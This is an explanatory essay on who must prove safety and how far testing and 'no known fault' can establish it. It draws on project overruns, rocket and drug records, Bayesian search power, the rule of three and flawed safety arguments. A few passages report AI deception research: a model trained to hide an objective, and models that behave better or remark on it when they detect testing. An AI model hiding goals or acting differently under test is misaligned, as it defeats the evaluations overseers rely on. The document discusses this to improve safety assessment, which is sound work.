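Builders can fairly complain that a worry a critic thinks of in a minute can take a team months to investigate, and that they will never build anything if they must answer every worry. A safety case helps a little, because it only has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable and so can leave some worries unanswered, but someone still has to decide which worries deserve an investigation.

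Computer security researchers have a rule, "POC or GTFO". POC stands for proof of concept, a working demonstration of an attack, and GTFO is a rude way of telling someone to leave. The LessWrong post *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends the same attitude towards warnings about AI. It argues that people remember the predicted disasters that happened and forget those that didn't, and that security researchers earn more when threats look serious. It adds that people who don't know a system well can easily imagine attacks that almost work, because they overlook what its defenders have already done.

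The post illustrates the rule with a guest at a party who warns the programmer who wrote fingerd, a network program from the 1980s, that its programming language makes it easy to corrupt memory by mistake. In one version, they agree on a defence against an attack that wouldn't have worked, and years later most of the internet goes down. In the other version, the programmer demands a demonstration. The guest spends eight weeks on it, finds that his first idea was wrong, and develops a real attack, which leads them to a better defence. The internet still goes down, because somebody invents a cleverer attack. The post claims only that a demonstration gives people correct facts to reason from. That seems right, but the guest was already right that the program was in danger before he could demonstrate an attack.

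One proposal is that the burden of proof depends on what each person claims. Someone who asserts a specific flaw must show it, but doubting a very confident claim of safety doesn't require finding a flaw. If a programmer says he is 99.99999% sure that his software has no serious flaw, a listener can reasonably disbelieve him, because even rich companies with large teams of skilled programmers release security fixes every month.

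The proposal works well in this example partly because software has such a bad record. A doubter in another field needs some reason of her own, such as similar claims that turned out to be false or a condition nobody has tested. Giving such a reason is far easier than proving a fault, but it takes more than saying "something might go wrong". Her doubt must also be large enough to change the decision. If the chairman claims 99.9% confidence and the engineer's doubts reduce it to 97%, the board should still build, but if they reduce it to 85%, it should not.

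A warning can also be both an assertion and a doubt. Boisjoly believed that cold would slow the seals, but he could support this only in part. His colleagues' recommendation not to launch below 53°F needed much less support, because its only claim was that nobody had flown the boosters in such cold. NASA's managers argued mainly about the first claim. A critic in Boisjoly's position might do better to keep the two claims separate and ask the managers for their evidence that the seals would work at 26°F.

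Even for a specific flaw, a demonstration isn't always necessary. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, repairs some crashes as security problems without waiting for an attack, because crashes of that type have often led to one. In 2006, when quantum computers had done little more than factor 15 into 3 and 5, cryptographers held a conference on codes that could resist them, because they had a mathematical proof that a large enough quantum computer would break the codes then in use. A commenter under the LessWrong post said that nobody should want a proof of concept (POC) of a misaligned superintelligence, and suggested changing the rule to "POC || admit you're unsure". A builder who can't demonstrate safety could also admit to being unsure.

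### Who must show what about advanced AI

The *Statement on Superintelligence* puts the burden of proof on the builders. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the statement in October 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton was among the signatories.

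Expert consensus is an indirect standard because it measures what experts think, and experts can be very wrong, as Rutherford was about atomic power. But requiring it stops a company from being the only judge of its own evidence. Wildavsky would have objected that people can't agree something is safe until they have some experience of it. A partial answer is that the statement's ban covers only superintelligence, so researchers could keep studying weaker systems. It is harder to know whether what they learned would apply to stronger ones.

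The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning resembles Shane Legg's argument that somebody more careless may get there first. That argument may be a good reason to go ahead, but it is not evidence that the system is safe. Anthropic still plans to publish reports on the risks of its models, but if it lacks a significant lead, a finding that its safeguards are inadequate need not stop the work.

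In September 2026 OpenAI published a text on safety cases for training runs. Such a safety case has to begin before the finished system exists, so it must rely on evidence from earlier models, tests during the run, and controls over what the unfinished system can reach. In several AI tests in 2026, developers wrongly assumed that their systems were cut off from the outside world. A safety case that depends on isolation should therefore treat it as a claim to test, and explain how the developers would find out during the run if the isolation failed.

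## Do surprises help or hurt? What past projects show

Even the most careful safety case can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so the reactor company's board still has to decide what to expect from surprises. One director thought the good and bad ones would cancel out, while the engineer expects most to be bad. Past projects offer some evidence, because planners often wrote down what they expected before work began.

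### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman (1967), in *The principle of the hiding hand*, gave the best-known argument that not knowing what lies ahead can help. He thought planners underestimate both how hard a project will be and how good they will be at solving its problems. People can't count on ideas they haven't had yet, so they take on tasks that need new ideas only when those tasks look easier than they are. Hirschman imagined a hiding hand, akin to Adam Smith's invisible hand, that keeps the difficulties out of sight until people have committed to the project.

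Suppose a factory will run into 50 units of trouble, its managers will find ways to avoid 40 of them, and it is worth building despite the remaining 10. A planner who foresaw all 50 but trusted the managers to avoid only 10 would expect 40 to remain, and might reject the factory. If he foresaw only 20 and still trusted the managers to avoid only 10, he would expect 10 to remain. He would then correctly decide to build, because underestimating the trouble would offset underestimating the managers.

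Hirschman's main example was a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river, in what is now Bangladesh. It opened in 1953 and made most of its paper from bamboo cut in forests upstream. In its seventh year the bamboo flowered, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. The dead stems fell apart on their way down the river, and new ones would take years to grow. The managers imported pulp at first. Then they had bamboo collected from villages across the province, cut other timber, and began searching for fast-growing plants that could partly replace bamboo. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply of raw material than its planners had intended.

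The trouble also has to come late, because people work hardest to rescue a project after they have put a lot of money and pride into it. Britain's scheme to grow groundnuts in East Africa ran into difficulties early, and its managers soon gave up. The Owen Falls power station in Uganda had similar money troubles at about the same time, but dams are hard to abandon, so its operators built power lines and found customers in Kenya. Hirschman conceded that the station's survival didn't prove that building it had been a good decision.

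He also acknowledged that one has to be "rather lucky" to be lured into problems one can solve, and that people who need the hiding hand are more likely to make major errors than people who can judge risks openly. He saw the hiding hand as a crutch for planners who lacked confidence, and hoped that describing it would persuade them to do without it. The chairman of the reactor company doesn't seem to lack confidence, so the argument gives him little support.

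### A test on 2,062 projects

Hirschman had studied eleven projects, all financed by the World Bank. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in large projects, tested the idea on 2,062 projects in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016). He and his colleagues had spent twenty years collecting the data, which cover 104 countries and the years 1927 to 2013.

To measure cost overruns, Flyvbjerg divided each project's actual construction cost by the planners' estimate when they decided to build, allowing for inflation. To measure benefits, he divided actual use in the first year, such as traffic on a road or power from a dam, by the forecast. If the hiding hand were typical, projects would cost more than planned, but their benefits would exceed the forecast by even more.

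A companion paper, *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015), also counted how often this happened. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, had pointed out that the hiding hand has an "evil twin", which hides difficulties that nobody then manages to solve. The last column of this table gives the share of projects in which benefits did better against their forecast than costs did.

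| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ forecast | Actual use ÷ forecast | Benefits outran costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 | 22% |

On average, then, projects cost 39% more than planned and attracted 10% less use. Benefits outran costs in 22% of projects and did not in the other 78%. These shares are based on only 327 projects, because Flyvbjerg had cost figures for 1,603 projects and benefit figures for 786, but both for only those 327. He later wrote of "80 percent for the 2,062 projects in my study", although the comparison was impossible for the other 1,735.

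Flyvbjerg argues that a railway can be judged on its first year, because projects that start below their forecast mostly stay there. Five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had 45% of the train passengers its planners had forecast for the opening year.

He also examined how Hirschman had reached his conclusion. According to Hirschman's biographer, Jeremy Adelman, the project managers Hirschman interviewed kept telling him that their projects had failed. Hirschman admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes, but didn't tell his readers. Several of the projects he praised went wrong soon afterwards, including the paper mill, which even one of his defenders calls a disastrous failure.

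The evidence is mixed on whether planners learn from their surprises, as Hirschman expected them to. Flyvbjerg found no clear trend in cost overruns across the 1,271 projects with a known opening year, and benefit forecasts seemed to get slightly worse. In the group of 327, though, cost overruns fell by about half a percent a year.

A cost overrun isn't always a surprise. When a new transport terminal in San Francisco went about $300 million over budget, the city's former mayor Willie Brown wrote that everyone had always known the estimate was too low. In public works, he wrote, "the first budget is really just a down payment." Flyvbjerg thinks that promoters often understate costs on purpose to get their projects approved. To the extent that they do, his figures measure dishonesty as well as ignorance, and can't show how much is due to each. That may not matter to a board that only wants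 to know how far to trust a promoter's budget, but it matters a good deal to someone asking whether surprises tend to help.

### The replies to Flyvbjerg

In 2018 the journal World Development printed three rejoinders to Flyvbjerg's paper. Lepenies (2018) argued that Flyvbjerg had used the wrong method, because a statistical test of many cases is a poor way to judge an idea drawn from close observation of a few. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, agreed that Hirschman had argued his case badly but thought much of his approach was still valuable. Sunstein had held a view like Lepenies's before he helped to test Hirschman's idea. Commenting on a draft of Flyvbjerg's paper, he said that Hirschman was describing a mechanism, rather as a novelist might, and not offering a hypothesis to be tested.

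Flyvbjerg answers that Hirschman made a claim about most projects, since Hirschman's book says people "typically" plunge into new tasks because the tasks look easy. But that sentence is about why people start tasks, not how the tasks turn out. In the magazine version, Hirschman wrote that people stuck with unexpected problems attack them "and sometimes even succeed", which is a much weaker claim than the one Flyvbjerg tested. Hirschman invited the stronger reading, though, by suggesting he had found a general principle of action, so both men are to blame for the confusion.

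The way Flyvbjerg and Sunstein sorted projects is a more serious difficulty. Suppose planners expect a bridge to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200, but it ends up costing 130 and bringing 190. It counts as a victim of the evil twin, yet the country is 60 better off for having built it. A bridge that cost 10% less than planned and carried exactly the forecast traffic would count in Hirschman's favour, even though nothing had been hidden from its planners. So the 78% can include projects that were worth building, and some of the 22% may not have needed ingenuity to rescue them.

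In the third rejoinder, *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Ika (2018) accused Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man and offered new data on 161 World Bank projects. According to Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, World Bank supervisors each recalled a project they knew and rated how it had gone from 1 to 7. Only 3% of the projects had both kinds of bad surprise, while the hiding hand was four times as common, at about 12%. Flyvbjerg objected that people remember their own projects favorably. He also objected that Ika had counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so supervisors answering at random would have reported success 57% of the time. Even if Ika's figures are right, the hiding hand occurred in too few projects to be typical.

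Ika and Room also thought that Flyvbjerg had left out wider benefits, such as the effects of a new railway on the towns along it. Flyvbjerg cited a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that wider benefits, where they exist, usually add 10 to 20%. Adding 20% to the average benefit in the table raises it from 0.90 to 1.08 times the forecast, still far below the 1.39 for costs.

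The best evidence for Hirschman came later, from dams, which had the worst cost overruns in Flyvbjerg's data. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, found the helpful hiding hand in 33% of their dams and the harmful one in 21%. The dams in the first group gained $11.3 billion in total, and those in the second lost $2.3 billion. Three quarters of all the dams did better than their planners had expected. They conclude that poor countries should sometimes go ahead with a promising dam before anyone has fully measured its risks.

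This conflicts with the 18% in the table, but the two studies counted differently. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein put every project in one group or the other, whereas nearly half of the World Bank's dams fell into neither. The later study also covers only dams that the World Bank had agreed to finance, and a lender that turns down weak proposals should see fewer bad surprises. That might be a reason to trust a dam that has passed such a review, but it gives little reason to skip the review.

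Nobody in this dispute denies that ingenuity sometimes saves a project. The comment about heat-resistant tiles under Pope's post also suggested this. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark cost 45% more and carried 90% more traffic than planned. A German light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten went 78% over budget and beat its passenger forecast by 158%. For large infrastructure in general, the evidence is against expecting such luck, though dams financed by a careful lender may be an exception.

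### The projects nobody started

None of these tests covers Hirschman's most interesting claim, which was about projects that would never have existed if their planners had known the truth. Testing it would require finding good projects that planners turned down because they saw the difficulties clearly, and estimating what those projects would have been worth. That is hard to do because projects that were never built have no accounts. If there are many such projects, ignorance does more good than Flyvbjerg's figures can show, because his data include only projects that somebody decided to build.

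The same gap can also make surprises look worse than they are. Suppose ten bridges would each cost 100 to build. Engineers estimate 80 for five of them and 120 for the other five, so their estimates are right on average. The government has money for five bridges and chooses the five with the lowest estimates. Every bridge it builds then goes 25% over budget, although the engineers had no tendency to guess low. The five it rejected would have cost less than estimated.

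This effect probably explains part of the overruns, but they are no less of a warning. Somebody chose the reactor too, presumably because its forecasts looked better than those of the alternatives, so its board should expect to be disappointed for the same reason as the government in the example.

Failures can also be missing from the data. Flyvbjerg discarded about half of the benefit figures he found because their quality was too low, and he suspects that badly run projects are less likely to keep good records or release them. If so, the true averages are worse than the ones in the table.

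### First attempts at new technology

Most of the projects Flyvbjerg studied were roads, and people had built roads before. The chairman's reactor is the first of its kind, so records of first attempts may be a better guide.

In March 2006 SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, crashed into the Pacific on its maiden flight. Many people said that new rockets usually fail the first time. In *Our rockets always blow up*, an article for the online magazine The Space Review, Day (2006) checked this by listing the first attempt to reach orbit by each family of launch vehicles. He found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures, so slightly more than half succeeded.

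That is much better than Beth, the researcher in the rocket dialogue, would have led us to expect, although Day's engineers did have Newton's laws. It is also remarkable because rockets have so little room for error. Day points out that a rocket crashes if it loses an engine, whereas an aeroplane can glide to a landing.

In one way, the count makes first attempts look more successful than they were, because some of the successful rockets had already flown as missiles. The rocket that put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957 is counted as a success, but the missile it came from had failed on its first flight that May, so its engineers had already run into some of the unexpected problems.

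First flights since 2006 have also had mixed results. SpaceX's Falcon 9 reached orbit on its first attempt in 2010, as did Blue Origin's New Glenn in 2025. Rocket Lab's Electron failed on its first flight in 2017, as did Japan's H3 in 2023, and both later flew successfully. These are only examples, so they can't show whether the rate has changed.

New drugs fail much more often than new rockets. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, studied drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and estimated that a drug entering human trials had a 7.9% chance of winning approval in the United States. The biggest obstacle was the second phase of trials, where researchers first seriously test whether a drug helps patients, and only about 29% of drugs got past it. Among the late-stage failures from 2013 to 2015 for which companies gave a reason, about half of the drugs hadn't worked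 well enough and about a quarter had safety problems.

Drug researchers also get good surprises. Pfizer tested sildenafil as a treatment for angina, got disappointing results, and ended up selling it as Viagra. But a typical new drug isn't rescued this way, and anyone who counted on it would lose a lot of money.

The figures for rockets and drugs show how often first attempts succeed, but a low success rate is a bad surprise only if the builders expected a higher one. A company that starts thirteen drugs and expects one to reach the market has made an accurate forecast. Judging whether the builders were too hopeful would also require a record of what they expected.

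Success rates also depend on which projects one counts. Day's lists include ten countries' first attempts to reach orbit. The Soviet Union, France, China and Israel succeeded, while the United States, Japan, Britain, India, Brazil and North Korea failed. That is a success rate of 40%, against 52% for all new rocket families. Among drugs, the approval rate was about 5% for cancer and 24% for blood disorders. The chairman could compare his reactor with earlier chemical plants, most of which presumably work, while the engineer could compare it with new rockets, which would be reference class tennis again. A reactor that differs from a working one only in size has more in common with the chemical plants than with the rockets, unless size is what makes it dangerous.

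### Cost, performance and safety

The evidence is clearest for cost. In every type of project that Flyvbjerg studied, the average cost was above the forecast. But Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that studies of American regulations, based on fairly small samples, found no consistent bias in the forecasts. Companies that have to meet a new rule sometimes invent a cheaper way to comply, which is close to what Hirschman had in mind. Someone planning a large structure should still expect it to cost more than forecast.

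This affects how much danger is worth accepting. Suppose the reactor's gain of 100 units is 300 in benefits minus 200 in costs. If its costs and benefits turn out like those of the average power plant in the table, it will cost 272 and bring in 282, leaving a gain of 10. A fatal fault would still cause a loss of 900. The board's break-even point then falls from a 10% chance of a fatal fault to about 1%, even though no one has learned anything new about the fault.

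Forecasts of performance are also too optimistic, but by less. Roads and bridges attracted about 4% less use than planned, and rail 34% less, though these figures measure demand rather than whether the project works. The Channel Tunnel's technical forecasts turned out much better than its financial ones. Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* quotes Flyvbjerg, who describes the tunnel as fast and convenient to use. But it went 80% over its construction budget, earned half the forecast revenue, and by his account cost the British economy $17.8 billion more than it was worth.

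Flyvbjerg also estimates that about one in ten very large projects comes in on budget, one in ten finishes on schedule, and one in ten delivers the promised benefits. He multiplies these to conclude that about one in a thousand achieves all three. That figure is probably too low, because a project that meets one of these targets is more likely to meet the others. For example, a project that finishes on time has avoided one of the main reasons for going over budget.

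We can't infer much about safety from these figures. A road that costs 24% more than expected is not evidence that new roads are dangerous. Whether safety surprises tend to be good or bad also depends on whose expectations we start from. A project can cost more or less than its builder expects, but if he expects his plant to kill nobody, any surprise about the number of deaths has to be bad. Someone who expected the Large Hadron Collider to destroy the world, on the other hand, has had only good surprises so far.

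The Castle Bravo test shows that a surprise can improve a project's performance while making it far more dangerous. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, a kind of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a lot of energy. They expected lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But the fastest neutrons split it too, producing more tritium and another neutron each time. The extra tritium fused, and the extra neutrons set off more reactions in the bomb's uranium.

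Fallout fell on inhabited islands, which the Americans did not begin to evacuate until the next day, and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members got radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September.

Yudkowsky said it would be surprising if a mistake made a first rocket go twice as high on half the fuel. Bravo's designers made a somewhat similar mistake, and their bomb released 2.5 times the energy they had forecast. By the method Flyvbjerg uses to score power plants, which divides output by forecast, that would be a great success. But when a device is dangerous because of the energy it releases, releasing far more than planned is a failure. The engineer's runaway reaction would be the same kind of surprise, since the chemicals would react faster than planned.

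One bomb can't show how often this happens. Five weeks later another device in the same series, Koon, produced only about a tenth of the expected yield, but few people remember it because a weaker explosion hurts fewer people. To learn whether builders tend to underestimate danger, one would have to compare many of their advance estimates with the accidents that followed. For the space shuttle, that comparison showed that NASA's managers had badly underestimated the danger, but they were one group with one vehicle. The reactor's board can add a third to the budget based on Flyvbjerg's averages, but it has no such average for the danger from a reaction that its chemists have overlooked.

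## How much it shows that no failure has been found

Suppose the reactor's board asks its chemists to look for a reaction they may have overlooked, and after three months of searching they report that they found nothing. How reassuring this is depends on the *detection power* of their search, the chance that it would have found a fault if there were one.

Imagine 200 companies in the same position. Half of their reactors have a fatal fault, which matches the 50% prior in the original example. Each company runs a search with a detection power of 90%, so the searches find 90 of the 100 faults and miss 10. If no search raises a false alarm about a sound reactor, 110 companies will find nothing, and 10 of those will have a reactor with a fatal fault. The chance of a fault for a company that finds nothing has therefore fallen from 50% to about 9%.

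If a project has a 50% chance of containing a fault, and a search would detect that fault with probability d, then the chance that a fault remains after the search finds nothing is (1 − d)/(2 − d). This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

| Detection power | Chance that a fatal fault remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
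| 99% | 1% |

If nobody looked for a fault, the detection power is zero, and "no known fault" leaves the board's probability of a fault at 50%. To bring that probability below the break-even point of 10%, the board needs a search with a detection power of about 89%. If the prior probability had been 90%, it would need nearly 99%.

The board probably doesn't know the detection power. The chemists' method might have caught 99% of fatal faults, or it might have been the wrong method and caught none. If the board thinks these equally likely, the remaining chance of a fault is about 34%, about the same as after a search that finds half of all fatal faults. A second search would help much more if it were independent of the first, since two independent searches that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 1%. But a second team that works from the same drawings and the same table of reaction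 rates may miss whatever the first team missed.

The company can measure detection power by planting faults, for example by having somebody alter 20 details in a copy of the drawings and counting how many its reviewers find. In an exercise of this kind that Anthropic described in March 2025, one group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover what it was. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Such exercises are much better than guessing, but people can plant only the faults they can think of, so a good score is least informative about unknown unknowns.

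### Side effects and ghosts

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn apply the same reasoning to arguments from ignorance in general. They argue that the textbook examples are weak rather than invalid, and that other arguments of the same form are good. "This drug has no side effects, because nobody found any in fifty experiments" has the same form as "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't." The first is far stronger because experiments often detect side effects when there are any. Nobody could prove that ghosts don't exist even if there were none, so the lack of a proof is about equally likely whether or not they exist, and is no evidence that they do.

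They also tested whether ordinary people judge such arguments this way. Participants read short conversations in which one person tried to convince another that a drug did, or did not, have side effects. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and the listener began with either a strong or a weak belief. Participants then rated how convinced the listener should be. Participants found the negative arguments somewhat less convincing than the positive ones but didn't dismiss them, and they gave higher ratings when there were more experiments or when the listener already leaned towards the speaker's conclusion. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) later reported further experimental support.

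The effects in these results go in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but the results don't show that people get the sizes of the effects right. A drug trial is also an easy case, because everyone knows roughly what it is for.

The chairman's reply is weak by this standard. Suppose the reactor has a 50% chance of having a fatal fault, and that if it had one, the engineer would have a 5% chance of proving it before the reactor was built, which may be generous. Her failure to prove a fault then lowers the chance that there is one from 50% to about 49%. So "you do not know it cannot work" is evidence for the reactor, but very slight evidence.

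### Twenty-four flights without a loss

Running the machine is another way to search for failures. Suppose each flight of a rocket has the same chance p of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n flights without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so we can calculate how large p could be before a clean record would be surprising.

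Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. The *rule of three* states this result: if nothing has gone wrong in n trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

The space shuttle had made 24 flights without losing a crew before *Challenger*. The rule gives 3/24, or one in eight (about 12% by the exact calculation). The record was compatible with a vehicle that would lose a crew on roughly every eighth flight. It was also compatible with the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, which gives a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, and with the managers' 1 in 100,000, which makes 24 safe flights almost certain. Since the managers' figure made the record only about 1.3 times as likely as the engineers' did, the flights gave hardly any reason to prefer it. To support 1 in 100,000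 from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights, or one a day for some 820 years.

Even this assumes that the next flight would be like the previous 24. The boosters had never flown in weather as cold as it was on the morning *Challenger* was lost, so n was zero for a launch in such cold.

The rule uses only the results of the trials. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what was known about the rate beforehand. If a hundred similar vehicles had already flown safely for decades, people could reasonably be confident after 24 more flights that the rate was much lower than 3/24. A builder who wants to claim a rate lower than 3/n needs evidence from outside the trials.

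The same arithmetic applies wherever people test something on a sample and then use it on a large scale. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or a thousand cases among a million patients. If an AI system gives no dangerous answer in 10,000 test conversations, it could still give 300 a day across a million daily conversations. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a post to which the statistician contributed, criticises evaluations of catastrophic AI risks for often leaving out statistical uncertainty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer often cannot honestly make a flat statement such as "deploying this system poses no unacceptable risk", although safety cases tend to have one as their main claim.

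Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found a partial solution to the problem in 2025. A question that gets a harmless answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one, so they estimated that chance for each test question. They then measured how the largest chance grew as they added questions, and extended the trend to predict the results for up to a thousand times as many. The method makes clever use of near misses, but it relies on the trend continuing and on users asking similar questions to the testers'. An AI system may also behave better when it detects a test, in which case extra tests of the same kind provide less evidence of safety than the rule of three suggests. Testers reported in 2025 that some models' outputs mentioned being tested.

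### A million years of testing

Some industries require failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked through the case of software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Suppose its chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that only just meets that standard will fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. Ten copies running side by side would reduce the wait to about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

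They also considered whether one could reach the aircraft standard by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend had continued perfectly, programmers would have needed to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

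Another idea is to have several teams write the program separately and use the output most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a thousand flights and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together only once in a million flights. But experiments with such programs cast doubt on that independence, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Proving independence to the required standard would again take far too much testing.

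Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and gave a simple rule of thumb. If you had no strong opinion about a system beforehand, and it has run for a certain time without failing, there is about an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, you would need to have already watched the system run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

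Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought the basic message still held, although computers had become fast enough to simulate very long periods of use. Relying on such a simulation means trusting that the simulator behaves like the real world and that the program checking the answers recognises a wrong one. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of one in 10 million each time it was called upon, and the one for a proposed new British reactor needed one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that readers credited them with a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, below which no failure probability could be proved, when they had said only that the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

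Some cases are easier. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that one can put a useful number on software reliability in at least one realistic case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli allow that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second.

Airliners have an excellent safety record, even though nobody can prove them safe by testing. But that record came afterwards, from an enormous number of flights, and could not have justified the first one. Strigini (2025) recalls that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus had got from a requirement of one in a billion to the claim that its aeroplanes met it. Feynman asked NASA a very similar question.

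### Faults seen only once

A record of minor faults can show more than a record of no disasters. Suppose the company has run small versions of its reactor for a year and logged 50 incidents, none of them serious. Three kinds of trouble, such as a sticking valve, happened ten times each, five kinds happened twice each, and ten kinds happened once each. These counts can be used to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a kind nobody has seen.

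Alan Turing worked on a problem of this form while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Here it is 10/50, or 20%. An incident in the log would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 49 if its kind occurs nowhere else in the log, which is true of ten of the 50. If the next incident is like the others, it therefore has about a 20% chance of being of a new kind.

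A related formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many kinds of trouble remain unseen. It divides the square of the number of kinds seen once by twice the number of kinds seen twice. For the reactor that gives 100/10, so there are probably at least ten more kinds that the company has not seen. If all 18 known kinds had appeared several times, both estimates would be near zero, and the chairman could fairly say that his engineers had seen most of the kinds of trouble small reactors have.

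He could not say it about large ones, because both formulas assume that future incidents come from the same source as past ones. The formulas also count a leaking tap and a burst vessel as one kind each, so they don't show whether any of the ten missing kinds is fatal. Still, this is one of the few ways to learn about unknown unknowns from data, and it requires little beyond writing down the company's small failures. A company that wants to announce a perfect record has some reason not to write them down.

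### When the safety argument is wrong

Testing can't establish very low probabilities, so people who claim them usually rely on theory. For example, a chemist calculates that a mixture can't get hot enough to burst its vessel, or a physicist calculates that an accelerator can't make a dangerous black hole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster assuming the argument is sound, but the public wants to know the probability given that the argument might be wrong.

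Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound, and write ¬A for "not A". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so you give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. You also think disaster would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, say one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times what the report claims, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

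More than one in a thousand papers may be flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers in one large database, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into mistakes in the background theory, in the model of the particular case, and in the calculations. Calculation mistakes are more common than one would hope. Hospital staff, for example, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that a slip can kill.

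Their main example is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists considered whether it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the stars are still there. From this, one group calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated limit.

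The argument had a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it looked. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed, and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

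Two physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. Several theories imply that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and in that case those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If both of these arguments were wrong and the black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see are still intact. Ord and colleagues thought this much better than a single argument, because each one guards against a failure of the one before. They still wanted more work on the chance that all three were flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the two physicists, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.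 No human argument is reliable enough for us to accept such a figure as it stands.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

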